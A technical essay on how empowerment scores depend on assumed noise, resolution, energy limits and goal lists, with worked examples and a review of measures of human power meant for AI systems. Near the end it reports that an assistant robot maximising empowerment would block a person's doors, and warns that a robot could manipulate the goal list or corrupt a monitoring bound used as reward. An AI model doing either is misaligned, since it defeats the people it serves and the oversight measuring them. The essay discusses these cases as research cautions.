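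They also cap the score at 82 nats, because they found that planning needs a certain amount of empowerment but doesn't keep improving with more. Taken literally, 82 nats would mean about 10^35 distinguishable futures. In a block-pushing task, 86% of the saved models exceed the cap. Any cap between 55 and 129 nats leads to the same conclusions about which models plan well.

### The variance of a network's output

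Other methods train neural networks to estimate the mutual information directly. *Efficient Empowerment* (Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt, 2015) uses networks that give a mean and a spread for the next state after each action. If such a network learns by maximising the probability of its training data, the best value for the variance is the mean squared error of its predictions. In a deterministic world with a high signal-to-noise ratio, cutting the root-mean-square error to a tenth therefore adds 3.32 bits per direction to the estimated empowerment. In their pendulum experiment, Karl and colleagues used the known equations instead of a learned model, and they don't report the spread they assumed.

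A single Gaussian can also greatly overestimate the spread of outcomes. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if an action has two separate groups of outcomes, the network puts the mean between them and makes the variance large enough to cover both. Suppose a ball bounces 1 metre to the left or right at random, and the agent can shift its landing point by up to 10 centimetres. If a sensor locates the ball to within 1 centimetre, the agent has more than 2 bits of empowerment. Modelling the outcomes as a single Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 metre lowers the estimate to less than 0.01 bits.

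The alternative is to predict the action from its outcome. Karl, Soelch and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment*, train one network to propose random actions, with distribution ω, and another to infer the action u from the states before and after it, with distribution q. The average of

log q(u | before, after) − log ω(u | before)

is never more than the mutual information, and it equals the mutual information if q is exactly right. Training adjusts both networks to make it as large as possible.

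Both distributions are Gaussians whose variances are set by the networks. If the proposed actions have standard deviation σ_ω, and the second network infers them with a typical error of σ_q that matches its predicted standard deviation, the average score is log₂(σ_ω/σ_q) bits. Stretching the state space does not change the score, because a network can learn to infer the same action from the stretched readings. The score still depends on the network's accuracy, and is 3.32 bits if the error is a tenth of σ_ω and 6.64 bits if it is a hundredth.

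The pendulum equations that Karl and colleagues list for the 2017 experiment contain no noise, so the second network could in principle infer the torque exactly, and the score has no upper limit. The network's remaining error keeps the score finite in practice, so training for longer or using a larger network could increase every score.

This may also affect the shape of their landscape, which is the sum of one-step scores along simulated runs and peaks at the upright position. According to the equations, one unit of torque changes the next speed by 0.15 radians per second in every state, except where the speed reaches its limit of 8. With equal noise everywhere, one-step empowerment would therefore be the same at the top and at the bottom. The differences in the landscape apparently come from the speed limit or from the network being more accurate in some states than in others. Karl and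 colleagues obtained a similar landscape with five steps, which gives gravity time to change the effect of an early push.

Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) test sensitivity to an assumed noise level in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*. Their agents choose among 50 learned behaviours, called skills, and empowerment is the information that a randomly timed future state contains about which skill the agent chose. Without noise, empowerment would be 5.59 bits for any state from which the skills follow separate paths, however close together those paths are. So the researchers add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the actions, which range from −1 to 1, in all their environments.

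In a maze with a simulated four-legged robot, they varied this standard deviation from 0.0001 to 0.1 and found that the final estimate was "highly robust". This is surprising, because reducing the noise a thousandfold could add almost 10 bits per direction if the limited number of skills didn't prevent it. The estimate probably changed little because their model has a second source of blur. It represents the future states of each skill by a Gaussian in a 256-dimensional latent space, with the variance fixed at 128 in each dimension. The formula also doesn't allow the predicted density to exceed 1, so the model can't represent the sharply concentrated futures that very small action noise would produce.

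The test therefore shows that the action noise hardly matters in this model. Garg and colleagues didn't also vary the latent variance, so the assumed resolution could still matter. They tracked only the estimate on validation data, so the order of individual states could have changed.

Garg and colleagues also adapted four earlier estimators to the same data. One gave nearly every position in the maze the maximum score for 50 skills. Another, which measures the information about single actions instead of skills, gave values they call "virtually unbounded".

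## Ways to choose, fix or report the scale

Salge and colleagues argue in their 2013 review that removing the assumed limits, by giving the agent perfect sensors and unlimited actions, would leave no differences in empowerment to measure. In their example, an agent that plans 100 steps ahead in a maze of 100 squares can reach every square from every other, so its empowerment is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, wherever it stands. Empowerment is also the same in every state if the sensors record every action the agent has taken, because each action sequence then produces a different reading. Its value is the logarithm of the number of sequences, which is 11.6 bits for five actions and five steps.

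Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". An all-knowing and all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one place to another. They compare it to the gods of the Trojan War, who intervened through human fighters with limited knowledge and power.

The same thing can happen in a continuous world. Take a robot in a corridor 10 metres long, with noise too small to matter. If it can travel 1 metre within the horizon, it can reach 2 metres of the corridor from the middle but only 1 metre from either end, so the middle scores 1 bit more. If it can travel 10 metres, it can reach the whole corridor from anywhere, and every position scores the same.

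If the limit on actions stays fixed, shrinking the sensor noise favours the states with the most controllable directions, however tiny the movements, rather than flattening the landscape. A modeller who picks a very small noise level to avoid influencing the result therefore still affects how the states rank.

Some noise can be useful. In their review, Salge and colleagues describe a method for planning far ahead that keeps only the few action sequences that contribute most to empowerment and extends them. With a little noise, the method favours sequences that end far apart, because their outcomes overlap less. Without noise, two sequences that end side by side are as good as two that end far apart. They leave open how much power and resolution an agent should have.

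### Limits from the agent's own body

One way to set the scale is to measure the agent. An engineer can look up or test a motor's maximum torque and an encoder's resolution. This fits the original purpose of empowerment, which was to describe what a particular body can do in a particular environment.

*Keep Your Options Open*, a 2008 paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, discusses an experiment in which simulated agents evolved actuators that maximised their empowerment. Many quite different designs did equally well because the model restricted only the actuators' bandwidth. Real actuators also have mechanical limits and use energy, and the paper predicts that modelling both would narrow the range of good designs.

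In the experiments on sensor evolution, agents lived on a grid with a source of a marker substance. Those near the source evolved sensors that located it in two dimensions, while those far away evolved sensors that indicated only its direction. But the experimenters had to penalize each sensor slightly, because an extra sensor never lowers channel capacity. Empowerment alone therefore can't be used to choose its own resolution.

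It also follows that an agent can gain empowerment without gaining any influence. Salge and colleagues describe a grid with a box that the agent can push. If the agent can't see the box, all squares have the same empowerment. If it can, the squares near the box score higher, because two routes to the same square may leave the box in different places. Yet the agent can bring about exactly the same states of the world as before. (When the box is too heavy to move, seeing it makes no difference.)

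Csaky proves a limit on this effect, though no such limit exists for continuous readings. The capacity from actions to the full state exceeds the capacity from actions to the observation by at most the uncertainty about the state that can remain after the observation. For example, if the agent's final position never leaves more than four possible places for the box, seeing the box adds at most 2 bits.

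Whether this is a fault depends on what the score is for. Salge and colleagues include sensing on purpose, because an agent can't reliably repeat an effect it never notices. That is a good reason if the score guides the agent's own behaviour, but a poor one if other people use the score to judge how much power a machine has. A bulldozer with no working sensors has zero empowerment but can still knock down a house. Scoring control over the full state would avoid this problem, but the state of a continuous world has no built-in resolution, so the modeller would need a new assumption about noise.

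A simulated agent, like those of Shah and colleagues, has no physical body whose noise and torque limits can be measured. A modeller could instead take these values from the data sheets of a real encoder and motor, so that the scores would at least describe a machine that could be built.

### A declared convention

If the values can't be taken from nature, researchers can agree on them. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) propose this in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, as part of a scheme for measuring the energy efficiency of machines in bits per joule. The scheme has one figure for learning and another, based on empowerment, for control.

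Researchers make empowerment finite by either dividing the final observation into steps of size ε or assuming an explicit noise model. They should report the step size or noise model and use the same one for every system they compare. The outcome is normally what the agent observes. Researchers with access to a simulation's full state may also report empowerment over that state, but should label it as a different and stronger setting.

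They limit actions by energy. Their cost-constrained curve gives, for each average energy budget, the largest mutual information that any distribution of actions can achieve. This is the usual capacity under a power limit, but it measures actions in joules instead of by their mean square and covers a range of budgets. The slope of the curve shows how much empowerment another joule would add.

Takahashi and Hayashi recommend reporting this curve rather than a single ratio of bits to joules. The best ratio depends only on the largest gain, so it can be higher for a system that has less empowerment at larger budgets. For example, compare the trolley with gains of 2 and 0 to the cart with gains of 1 and 1, and suppose that the noise variance is 1 and each unit of mean-square action uses 1 joule. Both vehicles are most efficient when they use almost no energy, where their ratios approach 2.89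 bits per joule for the trolley and 0.72 for the cart. But the cart has more empowerment at every budget above 12 joules.

The ratio also depends on how much energy a machine uses while idle. If each vehicle needs another 100 joules to stay switched on, the best ratios are 0.027 bits per joule for the trolley and 0.031 for the cart. The cart has the higher ratio when idle use is above about 23 joules, and the trolley does below that. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore ask researchers to report idle energy separately from the energy that control adds. By default they count all the energy the agent needs to act and observe, including energy for motors, computing, sensing and communication.

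Their checklist asks for the following:

- which energy flows count, and where the researcher measured them
- any energy that the system stored or passed on as useful work
- the "do nothing" behaviour that serves as the baseline, and its energy use
- the resolution or noise model
- the horizon, the sampling period and how the system resets between trials
- the duration and average power
- the method for estimating the information

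Takahashi and Hayashi call their results benchmark-relative and consider comparisons meaningful only between systems that share the same conventions. A physical reference point exists, about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at room temperature, but present machines are far from it. Their only worked example concerns learning, and they don't calculate a curve for an actual robot.

Such a convention would let anyone reproduce a score and would stop researchers from choosing a scale that favours their own system. It would not ensure that the scores are right. Takahashi and Hayashi offer no rule for choosing ε, and changing the assumed error by 2 centimetres was enough to reverse the ranking of the trolley and the cart.

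Using the same noise model for every agent also fits badly with the idea that sensors are part of the agent. Suppose one robot locates objects to within a millimetre and another to within a centimetre. If each is scored with its own sensor noise, the scores reflect both strength and sensing, whereas scoring both with centimetre noise ignores the first robot's better sensor. Either choice may be reasonable, depending on whether the comparison is meant to include sensing.

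### Rankings that hold over a range of scales

In the linear model, empowerment depends on the energy budget P and the noise variance N only through their ratio. A curve of empowerment over all energy budgets at one noise level therefore also gives the values for every other noise level, as long as all the noise variances change by the same factor. A modeller can compare states across all budgets instead of choosing one, and report only the rankings that hold at every budget.

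Research on collecting sensor data offers a precedent. *Phase-space entropy at acquisition reflects downstream learnability* (2025) ranks ways of acquiring data by a change in entropy that depends on the size of an analysis window. When the right size is uncertain, the paper recommends a "staircase multi-scale audit", which computes the ranking at a series of sizes and looks for a plateau where neighbouring sizes give similar rankings. The audit then uses the smallest size on the plateau or a weighted combination of several sizes. According to the paper, a badly mismatched size can reverse the ranking.

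For empowerment, it seems safer not to settle on one scale at the end, because a ranking can be stable across a plateau of scales even if none of them is right for the agent. A modeller could proceed as follows.

1. Write down the outcome variables, the horizon, the kind of limit on actions and where the noise enters. If there is real doubt about any of these, run the remaining steps for each alternative.
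2. Choose the lowest and highest ratios of P to N that are plausible for the agent, and give the reasons. The accuracy of the best available sensor and the largest error at which the machine could still do its job are natural ends for the noise.
3. Compute the score of every state at a series of ratios between these ends, each four times the last.
4. Repeat the calculation with different relative noise levels for the sensors, and with shorter time steps.
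5. For each pair of states, check whether the same one leads every time by more than the numerical error.
6. Report the pairs that pass as rankings. For the others, report the ratio at which the order changes.

With three or more directions, the order can change and then change back, so checking only the two ends can miss it. The shorter time steps in step 4 guard against artefacts like the pendulum's crossing, which testing more noise levels would not have exposed.

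With sensor noise and a pooled power limit, a shortcut covers all ratios at once. List each state's gains from largest to smallest. Compare the largest gains, then the products of the two largest, then the products of the three largest, and so on. If state X equals or beats state Y in every comparison, X has at least as much empowerment at every ratio. (Give X the shares of power that are best for Y, and it already does at least as well as Y. Its own best shares can only improve on that.)

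A third example vehicle is a slow cart with gains of 0.5 and 0.5. With P = 1, the ratios in the table correspond to position errors of 1 metre, 22 centimetres, 7 centimetres and 3 centimetres.

| P/N | Trolley (2, 0) | Cart (1, 1) | Slow cart (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 bits | 0.58 bits | 0.17 bits |
| 20 | 3.17 bits | 3.46 bits | 1.81 bits |
| 200 | 4.82 bits | 6.66 bits | 4.70 bits |
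| 1,000 | 5.98 bits | 8.97 bits | 6.98 bits |

If errors between 7 and 22 centimetres are plausible, the cart ranks first, the trolley second and the slow cart last across the whole range. If the range runs from 3 centimetres to 1 metre, the only ranking that holds throughout is the cart above the slow cart, which is obvious without any calculation. The trolley changes places with the cart at a ratio of 12 and with the slow cart at a ratio of 240.

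The modeller has to defend the choice of range, but a range is a weaker assumption than a single value, and a reader who disagrees with it can see from the crossing points what a different range would change. Scoring states by log volume, as Daubt and Redder do, amounts to reporting only the end of the range where the noise vanishes. The procedure's bigger drawback is that it leaves some pairs of states unranked. That is acceptable in a study that compares states, but an agent that has to move needs another rule for choosing between them.

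### Counting goals instead of outcomes

All these approaches keep the question of how many outcomes an agent can distinguish. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, ask how many goals a person could attain. They want a measure of human power that an AI system could protect without knowing what anyone actually wants, so they use a list of goals that a person might conceivably have. A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all those in which a room is clean. For each goal, C is the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, with a discount for delay. The person's power is

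log₂ (sum of C^ζ over all goals),

where ζ is a number greater than 1 that favours reliable success. Someone who can attain any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits. Heitzig and Potham consider ζ = 2 natural. If each of k goals comes about with probability 1/k whatever the person does, the score is then −log₂ k, the mirror image of full control.

Heitzig and Potham assume a finite world, but the formula should carry over to a continuous one. The score cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of goals, so it stays finite even without noise or a limit on actions. It also largely avoids the problem with better sensors, because goals concern the state of the world, and a sharper sensor adds power only if it helps the person attain one.

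In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues related this measure to empowerment through "goal revelation", the mutual information between a person's goal and the resulting course of events. This is how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching. They proved that their version of empowerment, which counts whole courses of events, is never smaller than goal revelation, and that goal revelation is never smaller than a lower bound that rises with the person's power to attain goals.

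High empowerment doesn't guarantee the other two. In their example, a person wants to enter one of four rooms, and an assistant robot decides which controls will work for the next three steps. If the robot enables a board of seven switches and blocks the doors, the person can flip any switch or wait at each step. This allows 8³ = 512 sequences of events, or 9 bits, but the person can't enter any room. If the robot enables the doors instead, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or not at all. This allows only 13 sequences, or 3.70 bits, but the person can reach every goal. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment will therefore enable the switches and block the doors.

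Goal revelation has a different weakness. Suppose there are two goals and the person attains whichever one they pursue 90% of the time. An observer learns 0.9 bits about the goal. Now swap the wiring, so that pursuing either goal produces the other one. The observer still learns 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want. Only the measure of attainment falls to zero. (This assumes that the person doesn't notice the swap and adapt, and the measure of attainment always depends on such a model of the person's behaviour.)

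Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, where every outcome was a possible goal and nothing was miswired. Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of environments, and goal revelation and the floor did so in 41.8%. They compare this to a coin flip, but random picks would agree only 2% of the time. On average, the state with the highest goal revelation was at the 98th percentile for empowerment. So empowerment is a fairly good guide in environments without irrelevant switches.

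### Whether goals replace the resolution

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues observe that human goals are few and coarse. For example, people care whether a room is clean, but not where each speck of dust lies. If they are right, a list of goals gives a resolution related to what people value, and that resolution can be finer for some variables than for others.

But somebody still has to choose how finely to divide the goals, and that choice can reverse a ranking just as the noise level can. Suppose each goal is to stand in a particular square of floor. The long corridor then offers more goals than the square room if the squares are 40 centimetres wide, but fewer if they are 1 centimetre wide.

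Noise returns as well if the goals are fine enough. Suppose a person can aim at any point on a line 90 noise standard deviations long, where the noise is a real disturbance such as wind. Dividing the line into equal goals gives these scores:

| Number of goals | Width of each, in noise standard deviations | Power with ζ = 1 | Power with ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits |
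| 30 | 3 | 4.70 bits | 4.49 bits |
| 90 | 1 | 5.11 bits | 3.72 bits |
| 900 | 0.1 | 5.17 bits | 0.52 bits |

With wide goals, the score depends only on the list and not on the noise. With ζ = 1 and narrow goals, the score levels off at a value set by the noise, somewhat above the empowerment of about 4.5 bits. Heitzig and Potham prove that this score can't be lower than the empowerment for a rational person making a single choice. With ζ = 2, dividing the goals further eventually reduces the score, because the person can no longer attain any of them reliably.

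In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham note that the list of goals will distort the measure if it divides some goals into many more variants than others, or if some goals are much broader than others. They propose making every state of the world model a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. The score then depends on how finely the model divides the world into states, which is the original problem again. They say independent critics should test the model's granularity and the choice of goals, among other things, because either could lead a system to overestimate how much power people have.

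The choice of goals also affects the tool that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose for monitoring AI systems in use. The tool calculates a lower bound on goal revelation from two averages in interaction logs, which are how often people attain the goal they pursue and how many goals on the list each interaction satisfies. With 16 goals, a success rate of 80% and two goals satisfied on average, the bound is 1.72 bits. Splitting each goal into two variants raises the bound to 2.50 bits if people still get the variant they want 80% of the time, although the system serves them no better. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against using the bound as a reward, because training a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement. They also warn that a robot that maximises people's power to attain goals could manipulate the choice of the list.
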